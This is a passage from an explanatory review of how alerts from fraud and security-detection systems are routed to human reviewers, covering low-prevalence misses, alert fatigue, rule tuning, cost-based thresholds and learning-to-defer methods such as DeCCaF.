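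Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the effect in email. Their participants did a simulated office job, handling 300 emails that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks), and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person at that rate faced only three attacks, so a single lapse changes their score by a third, and the result is stronger evidence about the group than about any individual.

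Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" to mean that as automated defences stop more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. But this depends on what the machine removes. A router that blocks attackers' addresses makes attacks rarer in the reviewer's queue, while a filter that removes harmless alerts makes them more common. In the worked example with a million items, the second filter raised the share of bad items from 0.9% to about 42%, so the reviewer was no longer looking for something rare. This is one reason the best threshold depends on the reviewer as well as the machine.

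#### Why people miss them

Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people need before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They measured sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell targets from harmless items, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence someone requires before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change reliably. People therefore missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms.

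Someone trying to make as few errors as possible would do the same. When half of the items are targets, "target" is the more likely answer as soon as the evidence favours it at all, but when 1% are targets, the evidence has to favour it by more than 99 to 1. The stricter criterion is a problem only because missing a bomb is so much worse than searching an innocent passenger's bag.

The laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect in the workplace. In the pooled studies, the shift was much larger when the experimenters told people after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly hear that there was nothing to find. A security analyst seldom gets such prompt feedback. In some experiments without feedback, the shift disappeared, and in some sorting tasks it reversed, with people beginning to count more items as targets. Caruso and colleagues also found signs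 of publication bias, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

It's also not clear that people miss rare targets when they are fully alert. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for this, how common the targets were added little to their predictions of who would miss one.

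Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, since two decades of research would be hard to explain otherwise. They gave participants no feedback, and the shift in criterion tends to be smallest without it, so there may have been less of a direct effect to find in their experiment. If wandering attention is a large part of the problem, shorter stints of reviewing could help, but they didn't test this.

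#### Attempts to reduce the effect

Trying harder doesn't reliably prevent the effect. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher who had studied breast cancer screening said that people have little voluntary control over it. Rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but they were still influenced more by how common a target was than by its reward.

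In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only brief bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Slower answers didn't help, which suggests that rarity and lack of time are separate problems, although some misses happen because people respond too hastily. In another experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught some of their own mistakes.

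False feedback can also work. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment with mammograms in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. An employer would struggle to keep up that deception for long. Adding known bad items to the queue is a more honest way to make targets common, and it also tests what reviewers miss.

### Accurate alerts about harmless activity

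The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. One practitioner in the survey similarly said that 1 in 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, but another said 50 in 200. Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

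An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centers (SOCs), partly to make sense of this contradiction. They found that some practitioners use the term only for alarms with no security event behind them, while others also count benign triggers. An analyst could therefore say that false positives are not a significant problem and still spend most of the day on harmless alerts.

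Their examples show how ordinary the causes can be. One SOC's client sold a kind of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm because the product's name resembled "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. Another team investigated a surge of unusual traffic and learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. A third wondered why a customer's network had gone quiet on a Friday, until they considered the working hours in the customer's country. Outdated versions of Java set off floods of alerts at companies that had knowingly chosen to keep them.

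Yang and colleagues' measurements fit these accounts, since about half of the alerts in their security operations centre were benign triggers. Despite this volume, the centre detected most of the known successful attacks within a day, although investigating them took 53 days on average.

A more accurate detector wouldn't remove most benign triggers, because the detector already worked as designed. The analyst is missing a fact about the organisation, such as who owns a machine or when staff work.

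### Right verdicts without reasons

Moosmann and colleagues tested whether analysts know why an alert is harmless when they dismiss it. The six test cases came from the security operations center where the 12 participants worked, and participants had access to the systems they used every day. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. An explanation counted if it showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst, so "Everything is normal" did not count.

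| Case | Type | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for security weaknesses | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
| Software developers' network traffic | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Infected machine contacting an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
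| Malicious script, blocked by antivirus software | Real | 10 | 4 |

On the four harmless cases, analysts gave 41 correct verdicts but only 14 valid explanations. Eleven of the 12 recognised the developers' traffic as harmless, yet only one could say why. Some confirmed they had judged the traffic by whether it felt normal.

The 83% overall accuracy is less impressive given that calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, analysts made the wrong call or gave no answer in 5 of 24 decisions. They had only six cases to judge, and a third were real, so the exercise tests understanding rather than fatigue. A long shift of harmless alerts might well produce worse results.

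A sample of twelve people from one SOC is too small to show how common the problem is. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have understood the cause but explained it badly. The paper also lists the alert in the Windows case as a false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that particular machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the verdicts counted as correct were wrong.

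Explanations matter because familiarity is a poor guide to whether an alert is harmless. An analyst who clears an alert because it looks like yesterday's harmless ones may also clear an attack that looks the same. An analyst who can't explain why an alert is harmless also can't write a precise rule to exclude similar alerts in the future.

### Surveys of burnout and alert volume

Much of what people say about alert fatigue comes from surveys. Ndichu and colleagues rely on industry reports for their account of high alert volumes, false positives and growing backlogs. Companies that sell security products publish many of these reports, and high figures help them sell those products. These companies may also survey their own customers, or count alerts differently from one another.

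Independent surveys have limits too. Alahmadi and colleagues asked senior contacts to forward their questionnaire, so the 20 respondents weren't a random sample, and nobody knows how many SOCs they came from. Their answers are still a useful check on the more dramatic figures. Nearly half said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, far below the volume at the supercomputing centre.

Surveys can show which tasks people find tedious and, if researchers repeat the same questions, whether complaints are growing, but they can't show that alerts cause burnout or that exhausted analysts miss more attacks. Earlier fieldwork that Alahmadi and colleagues cite traced burnout to management problems, including how employers assess performance. An analyst who is judged by the number of cases closed has a reason to rush even when there are few alerts.

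Researchers would have to grade analysts' decisions throughout a shift to measure fatigue directly. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly as the drop in accuracy since the shift began, but the evidence they cite for this drop is analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners.

### Grouping alerts and adding context

One event can trigger many alerts, so software that groups them saves people from investigating the same event repeatedly. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, the security operations center's software had reduced nearly 35,000 logged events across six cases to 24 alerts, few enough to judge in half an hour.

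Fewer alerts aren't necessarily easier to understand. The Windows case had two alerts, but more than 31,000 events lay behind them, and participants were unsure which events mattered. Grouping also makes mistakes more serious, since one wrong verdict can dismiss every alert in the group.

There is little evidence on how well newer grouping methods work in practice. Ndichu and colleagues graded the studies they reviewed by whether researchers had tested a method in a real SOC, on public test data or in a simulation, or only on limited or artificial data. Few of the 87 core studies tested a method in a real SOC, and the great majority of the main studies of grouping used public test data or simulations.

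Adding context deals more directly with benign triggers. Participants in the study by Moosmann and colleagues often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they wanted was already in the logs or the company's database of its machines, and they hadn't found it in time. In the easiest case to explain, a scheduled scan, a single lookup identified the machine as the company's own scanner. The three best performers checked the alert against the database and looked at several fields in the logs, while one of the weakest finished in 18 minutes without examining the details.

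It would make sense to show the machine's owner, its purpose and any recent changes next to the alert. The explanations that failed to help the fraud analysts described earlier listed the features that had moved a model's score, whereas an entry reading "company vulnerability scanner, runs every Tuesday" could resolve the alert. Moosmann and colleagues recommend adding context, but the evidence comes from comparing six quite different cases, and they did not test the same alerts with and without it.

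### Fixing noisy rules

If one rule produces hundreds of harmless alerts, the obvious solution is to fix the rule. This saves time, gives analysts less reason to distrust the tool, and makes real attacks a larger share of the remaining alerts. The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed reviewed their rules regularly for this purpose. They also said that people often write rules quickly to catch a new threat and never find time to revisit them.

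Rewriting a rule can be hard because the log may contain nothing that distinguishes an attack from harmless activity. Maintainers therefore often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of its antivirus program, Defender. Upgrades to Defender kept triggering the rule, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded all actions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. This stopped the false alarms, but it also lets an intruder who controls a machine account disable those tasks without triggering the rule.

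The objection to heavy tuning is that such blind spots accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended narrower than they began.

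Adding an exclusion is quick, and someone does it as soon as false alarms become a nuisance. But removing one means finding out why it was added and whether the reason still holds, and nobody has that job. Maintainers also didn't seem to take more care when a rule was the only one that detected an attack technique. About a quarter of the techniques in the collection had only one rule, and exclusions in those rules lasted as long as the others.

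Some exclusions are much easier to exploit than others. An attacker needs special privileges to place a program in a protected system folder, but only has to rename it if a rule ignores programs with a certain filename. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location. In earlier work, Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a live company network.

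These results do not show how many attacks the exclusions let through. Dhananjeyan and U studied the text of shared rules, which each SOC can adapt, and an old exclusion may still be right if the harmless software still behaves as it did. Leaving the rules alone would also create blind spots, because analysts would miss attacks behind alerts they had learned to ignore. Dhananjeyan and U think most exclusions were reasonable when someone added them.

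The objection is a good reason to tune carefully, but not to stop tuning. A maintainer can exclude one program by its full, protected path rather than by its filename, write down the reason, and set a date to review it. When there are too many old exclusions to review at once, it makes sense to start with the broad ones that any user could exploit, especially where no other rule covers the same attack.

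### Language-model assistants

Analysts can also ask a language model for help. The main field evidence on this is a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which followed 45 analysts in a security operations center for ten months. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the analysts made 3,090 queries, mostly to make sense of what they were seeing, interpret technical data and improve their writing, but they made the decisions themselves.

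That averages about seven queries per analyst per month, so the assistant can't have relieved them of much of the alert queue. The study describes how analysts used the model, but query records alone can't show whether they made better decisions or missed fewer attacks.

Microsoft tested its Security Copilot assistant in a randomised trial with 149 novices. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute a difference to the assistant, but novices may gain more from help than experienced analysts do, and Microsoft was evaluating a product it sells. Ndichu and colleagues class both studies as vendor and preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed tests with analysts in working SOCs.

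Practitioners seem to want much the same division of work as Singh and colleagues observed. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. Their main worry was that analysts would rely on the models too much. The earlier experiments with wrong machine verdicts partly support this worry, though models are improving fast, so these opinions may soon be out of date.

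Summaries carry a similar risk. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the summaries were more readable and consistent and could take less effort. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because a reader who sees only the summary has no sign that anything is missing.

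The model would probably be most useful for collecting the facts that Moosmann's participants couldn't find in time, such as who owns a machine and whether it often shows the flagged behavior. If the model links each fact to its source log entry or database record, the analyst can check it in seconds.

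## Which cases should be sent to a person?

An alert takes a reviewer's time and attention even when it turns out to be harmless. It therefore belongs in the queue only if the benefit of reviewing it is likely to outweigh that effort. A threshold follows directly from this condition.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a bank lets a payment through unless a reviewer stops it. Call the chance that the payment is fraudulent p, the chance that a reviewer recognises a fraud r, the loss that stopping it avoids L, and the cost of a review c. If nobody reviews the payment, the expected loss is p × L. If someone does, the bank pays c and still loses L when the payment is fraudulent and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Review is cheaper when

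p × r × L > c.

With c = 20, r = 0.8 and L = 1,000, a review saves 800 × p on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 20/800, or 2.5%. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 borderline alerts are harmless, so a queue can consist mostly of false positives even when the threshold is set correctly.

The threshold depends heavily on the amount at stake. With the same reviewer, a payment of 100 is worth reviewing only if the chance of fraud is above 25%, while for a payment of 10,000 a chance of 0.25% is enough.

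The threshold also depends on the kind of fraud. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of fraudulent payments when someone has taken over an account, but only 55% when a fraudster has talked the owner into paying. The reasoning is that a hijacked account leaves technical signs, such as an unfamiliar device, whereas a scam victim authorises the payment. In the example, those rates would put the threshold at about 2.4% for takeovers and 3.6% for scams. The rates are guesses, so a bank would need to measure its own.

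Reviewers sometimes stop honest payments too. If they do so 3% of the time, as *PixSim* assumes, the threshold rises only from 2.5% to 2.7% when each mistake costs 50, but to 6% when each costs 1,000.

### Why the score has to be a real probability

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the cases scored at 3% are bad. Suppose a machine gives a score of 5% to 1,000 payments, of which only 1% are fraudulent. The rule sends them all to a reviewer. Each review costs the bank 20 and saves it an average of 8, for a net loss of 12,000. If the machine's scores are too low, the bank spends less on reviews but loses more to fraud.

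A badly calibrated machine can still rank cases correctly, which may be enough if every case has the same L and r. But some scores also rank cases badly. *CT0* (2026) describes a test in which a transformer model for cybersecurity ranked about 1.59 million alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups, with enough time to review a quarter of the groups. The model's selection included only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts would have included 42.4%, and choosing at random about 25%. The model had little information besides the alerts' signatures and rough counts, so richer data might produce better rankings. Still, the result shows why a team should compare any new score with a simple count before relying on it.

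Calibration is also hard to maintain, because an organisation usually learns the truth only about the cases that someone reviews. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to human experts. If the model gets its first few answers to one kind of question right by chance, the system may stop sending those questions to experts and never collect the labels that would show it was wrong to stop. Their algorithm judges the model by the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the labels so far, so unfamiliar kinds of question go to experts until there is enough evidence to trust the model with them.

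### When there aren't enough reviewers

The cost rule might select 500 cases on a day when reviewers have time for 200. The best choice is then to rank the cases by expected saving, p × r × L, and work down the list until time runs out. Here are five invented payments, each of which costs 20 to review:

| Payment | Chance of fraud (p) | Chance a reviewer recognises it (r) | Amount at stake (L) | Expected saving |
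|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer | 4% | 0.80 | 5,000 | 160 |
| Possible account takeover | 10% | 0.85 | 1,000 | 85 |
| Possible scam | 10% | 0.55 | 1,000 | 55 |
| Small purchase abroad | 30% | 0.80 | 200 | 48 |
| Ordinary purchase | 2% | 0.80 | 1,000 | 16 |

Four of the five cases are worth reviewing. If there is time for only two, they should be the large transfer and the possible takeover. Ranking by the chance of fraud alone would have put the small purchase abroad first and the large transfer fourth.

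This ranking assumes that every review takes the same time. If one case needs an expert for three hours and another takes five minutes, it makes more sense to rank them by expected saving per minute of review.

The value of one more review is the expected saving from the best unread case. Here that case is the possible scam, so reviewing it would save 55 and cost 20. An extra reviewer who reads 12 alerts an hour would read 96 in an eight-hour day. That day's work would be worth the total expected saving on the next 96 cases, which is at most 96 × 55 = 5,280 and probably much less, because the savings shrink further down the list. If the best unread case were worth less than 20, hiring another reviewer would cost more than it saved.

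In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove a general version of this, with a cap on the share of cases that people can take. The best policy sends a case to a person if the machine's expected error exceeds the person's by more than a threshold. Without a cap, the threshold is zero, so a person takes every case on which they are expected to do better. With a tight cap, the threshold rises until only the permitted share of cases exceeds it, so reviewers spend their time on the cases where they are expected to reduce error most.

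That cost can change during the day. Saketos and colleagues' model assigns a cost to each waiting case, so adding a case to a long queue costs more than adding one to an empty queue. Suppose nine cases are waiting, reviewers finish one every five minutes, and each minute of waiting costs 0.40. A tenth case will wait about 50 minutes, which adds 20 to its cost and raises the threshold in the original example from 2.5% to 5%. The full rule also includes the delay to cases that arrive later. In Saketos and colleagues' experiments, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could keep up, but mattered a great deal when they couldn't. The model makes the optimistic assumption that experts are always right.

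*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) considers a similar problem on social platforms, where the number of posts and the capacity to review them both vary over time. A fixed daily quota works badly in these conditions because reviewers check posts that aren't worth checking on quiet days and miss some that are on busy days. A quota can also hide a staffing shortage, as it did at one bank that capped its alerts.

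### When more flags mean fewer catches

The calculations above treat r as fixed, but r may fall as the threshold drops. Reviewers have less time for each alert when there are more alerts, and they tend to miss bad cases when they are rare.

Suppose a machine flags 1,000 cases, of which 100 are bad, and reviewers recognise 90% of the bad ones, so they catch 90. Someone then lowers the threshold to avoid missing anything. The machine now flags 5,000 cases, of which 120 are bad, but the reviewers are rushed and recognise only 60% of the bad ones, so they catch 72.

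| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Bad cases among them | 100 | 120 |
| Share that reviewers recognise | 90% | 60% |
| Bad cases caught | 90 | 72 |

The 4,000 extra flags raised the machine's recall but lowered the pipeline's. They brought in 20 more bad cases, of which reviewers caught 12, but reviewers also missed 30 of the original 100 that they would otherwise have caught. At 1,000 per missed case, those 30 cost 30,000, or 7.50 per extra flag, on top of the 20 for reading each one.

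These numbers are invented, and a smaller loss of attention would reverse the conclusion. Reviewers would catch more bad cases with the larger queue if they still recognised more than 75% of those in it, since 90 is 75% of 120. Anyone who wants to lower a threshold needs to know how well reviewers perform at the new volume. An estimate from the old volume will make the change look better than it is.

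### Clear, review or act

So far, a payment has gone through unless a person stopped it. If the machine can also block payments, there are three options: clear the payment, send it to a reviewer, or block it automatically. Suppose that blocking an honest payment costs 100 in lost business and annoyance, and that reviewers never make this mistake. With the earlier figures for everything else, the expected costs are:

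| Chance of fraud | Clear | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 22 | 99 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 120 | 50 |

Clearing a case is cheapest when the probability of fraud is below 2.5%, blocking is cheapest above about 27%, and review is cheapest in between. At 50%, review is a poor choice because the reviewer would let a fifth of the frauds through.

The width of the middle zone depends on the costs. If blocking an honest payment cost 500, the upper boundary would move from 27% to 69%. If the machine could instead text the cardholder to ask for confirmation, and a needless message cost only 10, there would be no middle zone, because sending the message automatically would always cost less than paying 20 for a review.

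When staff are limited, the range of scores worth reviewing narrows at both ends. If a full queue raises the effective cost of a review to 40, only payments scored between 5% and 20% are worth sending. Review is most valuable at around 9%, where clearing and blocking would cost the same. When the machine can act alone, it is therefore a mistake to send reviewers the highest-scoring payments first, because many of those don't need a person.

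This rule goes back to the reject option in pattern recognition, which lets a machine decline to classify an item. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for using it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, the machine should reject an item whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the three zones this creates when there are two possible answers. With c = 0.2, the machine answers "bad" when the probability of "bad" is above 80%, answers "harmless" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything between. If c were above 0.5, the machine would never reject an item, since the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

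Chow's zones are symmetrical because both kinds of mistake count equally. When one kind counts more than the other, the two boundaries have to be set separately. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods for this, including one that minimises the weighted total of errors while keeping the share of rejected items below a limit.

All of this again needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also warns against using the rule with estimated scores. In practice, scores are always estimates, so it's safer to choose the boundaries by testing them on recent cases than to calculate them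 once from a formula.

How a system handles unread alerts matters as much as where the boundaries are. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that acts on every unreviewed alert and has analysts who are right 90% of the time. When analysts have time to review every alert instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The machine flags 98.4% of attacks, and review can only lower detection from there, because analysts dismiss some real attacks by mistake. If the system ignored unread alerts instead, more review would raise detection.

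### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends people the cases on which the machine is least certain, but some of these, such as blurry videos, may be hard for people too. Suppose the machine has a 60% chance of being right about one video and a reviewer has a 55% chance, while on a second video the machine has an 80% chance and the reviewer has a 95% chance. Chow's rule would send the reviewer the first video, where the reviewer is slightly less likely to be right than the machine. The reviewer would be more useful on the second, where they are more likely to be right.

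Learning to defer makes this comparison automatically. One model estimates the answer, another estimates how likely a person is to be right about the same case, and the case goes to whichever of the two, machine or person, is more likely to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who trained the two models together. Training penalizes the machine's errors on cases the machine decides and the person's errors on cases the person decides, and adds a fixed penalty for each case sent to the person.

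Training them together lets the machine specialise in the cases it will keep. Okati and colleagues prove that when a model shares the work with people, training it to handle every case can give worse results than training it for its own part. Leitão and colleagues object that this specialisation makes the system fragile. If the analysts are away for a day, the machine has to decide the cases it never learned to handle. It also can't give analysts useful advice on the cases it sends them. For a fraud team whose staffing varies, this seems a good reason to accept a slightly less specialised machine.

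Their other objections concern data and staffing. The original method needs a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts might review only about the hardest 5%. Versions for several people can require every analyst to judge every case, which would divide a team's capacity by the number of people in it. The method also assigns each case separately, so an analyst who is the best at every kind of case gets the whole queue.

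Even the true answers may be missing. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent or whether the analyst was right. Fraudsters also change their behaviour in response to the system, which then needs retraining on new data. But the new data contain human decisions only for the cases the system sent to analysts, so they don't meet the method's requirements.

#### FiFAR

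Public records of many analysts judging the same cases are scarce, so researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai made artificial ones in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023). They started with a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, then simulated the decisions of 50 analysts by taking the correct answer for each application and sometimes reversing it. The chance of a reversal depended on the application's details and, for many of the analysts, on a fraud model's score.

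The analysts were in four groups. The standard group used about twelve features of an application and paid some attention to the score. Another group was more likely to wrongly reject older customers, a third followed the score closely, and a fourth relied on fewer features. The researchers also varied how many cases the team could take, how many analysts were absent and how evenly the work was shared, giving 300 test scenarios in total.

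The simplest method, a three-zone rule, declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next-highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. Two other, more complex versions predicted each analyst's errors and tried to match cases to analysts. The loss measure counted each missed fraud as 1 and each wrongly declined customer as about 1/19.

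With a mixed team, the fraud model alone had a loss of 918. The simple rule reduced this to between 746 and 768, depending on the scenario. The two elaborate versions did worse than the simple rule, at 765 to 790. The researchers suggest that the training data had too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. Matching cases to people did help when all the analysts either followed the score, used few features or treated older customers unfairly, perhaps because their mistakes were easier to predict.

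Letting the team review half of the applications instead of a fifth made almost no difference to the loss under the simple rule. In one typical pair of scenarios, the loss fell from 752 to 749, even though the simulated analysts never got tired. A team that followed the score closely was less useful, with a loss of about 815 compared with about 740 for the standard team. That fits the earlier evidence that reviewers help most when their mistakes differ from the machine's.

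#### DeCCaF

A later system from the same company did better at matching cases to people. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, call it DeCCaF, for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. It learns from all the analysts' past decisions together and needs only one decision per application.
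3. A solver assigns a whole batch at once. It looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, while giving each analyst only as many cases as they can handle.

Both models are trained with more weight on expensive mistakes, so the system minimises cost rather than the number of errors. The capacity limits enter only in the last step, so a manager can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything. Assigning the batch together also means that a brilliant analyst gets the cases where they improve most on whoever else would have taken them.

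The test used teams of nine simulated analysts. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then divided these among the analysts and the classifier. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three ratios of the penalty for wrongly declining a customer to the penalty for missing a fraud. The table gives the average penalty for mistakes per 100 flagged applications, with a missed fraud counted as 1. "Older method" is an earlier form of learning to defer, adapted to respect the same limits.

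| Alerts | Cost of a wrong decline | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Older method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Fewer | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| Fewer | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| More | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| More | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| More | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

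Alves and colleagues report an average cut of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes, which is close to the gap between DeCCaF and the older method in these figures. Compared with random assignment, the cut averages about 13% but ranges from 1% to 19%. In the scenario in the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the test runs, which is no better than chance. When wrong declines had the lowest cost, the model of the analysts did worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right.

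The experiment's design fixed in advance how many cases people would take, so the results don't show how many they should take. The classifier and each of the nine analysts got about a tenth of the flagged cases, although a classifier could handle any number. This equal split made it easier to test whether the system modeled the analysts accurately, but a real team would want to choose the split.

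The main weakness is that the analysts are simulated. A formula linked their mistakes to the features of each application, and the system had to find a pattern that the researchers knew was there. Real analysts learn, talk to each other, have bad days and may change how they work when the mix of cases changes. The researchers also built each analyst to be cheaper, on average, than declining every flagged application, which guaranteed some benefit from using people. The *FiFAR* paper says that a working system would need data from real experts.

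If the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will go up, and a manager who looks only at error rates may think the analyst has got worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide better data for retraining.

#### Tired analysts and new kinds of fraud

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people are equally accurate all day. Their system counts how many cases a person has handled, so it can give hard cases to someone who is fresh and similar ones to the machine later, when the person is likely to be tired. In tests on image collections, it was more accurate than earlier methods for the same amount of human work. But the researchers chose how human accuracy changed during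 a session, with a short warm-up followed by a decline, and breaks had no effect. In one version, accuracy started at 90%, rose to 100% and fell towards 70%. Nobody knows yet whether the accuracy of fraud or security analysts follows a similar curve.

Changing data may be a bigger obstacle. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared learned deferral with simpler methods that estimate the machine's uncertainty. They tested both on eye images, including some unlike the training data, and concluded that the simpler methods may be promising. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose switching between deferral policies according to how uncertain the models are, and report better results than existing methods in fraud detection. A calibrated three-zone rule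 still looks like the sensible starting point for a team with little data on its own analysts.

### Tests with working analysts

No trial of learning to defer with working fraud or security analysts appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Such trials are difficult to arrange. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), for example, outlines a study with 40 participants but leaves it to future work and relies on simulation.

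The closest study is a Microsoft trial of a simpler way to divide the work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it labeled malicious at the front of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

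In normal use, Microsoft's product closes the reports it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Analysts in the trial judged every report, so Bono could calculate the results with and without those closures. With the closures, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

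The 6.5 figure comes from a sample on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono estimated a smaller gain, 3.1, for an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall in a queue where a fifth of the emails were malicious. At that level of recall, the agent and analysts together would catch about 70% of malicious emails, because the agent would pass on 80% and analysts would confirm 88% of those. Analysts working alone caught 79%. The difference could be due to chance, but a team that only reviews what this agent passes on can't catch more than 80% of malicious emails.

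To see how analysts would handle errors, Bono changed some of the agent's verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, analysts who saw the verdict were not significantly more likely to flag it too. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people read the emails the agent calls harmless, since they mostly agree with the agent.

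That conclusion may be too strong. Analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless, and they would catch none if the product closed those emails. In the trial, one in 20 of the emails the agent called harmless was malicious. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.54, the cost rule favours reading them if a missed phishing email costs more than 37 times as much as a review. Analysts took a little under a minute per email, so this threshold is about half an hour of an analyst's time. It would be about an hour at the lower share of malicious emails in Microsoft's own sample.

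Many missed phishing emails do no damage, but a successful one can cost far more than an hour's work. If analysts have time to spare, reading at least some of the emails the agent marked harmless is probably worthwhile, and they should do it without seeing the agent's verdict. The break-even cost in the trial falls from 37 reviews to 24 at the 83% catch rate of the analysts who worked alone.

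## When can a machine decide without a person?

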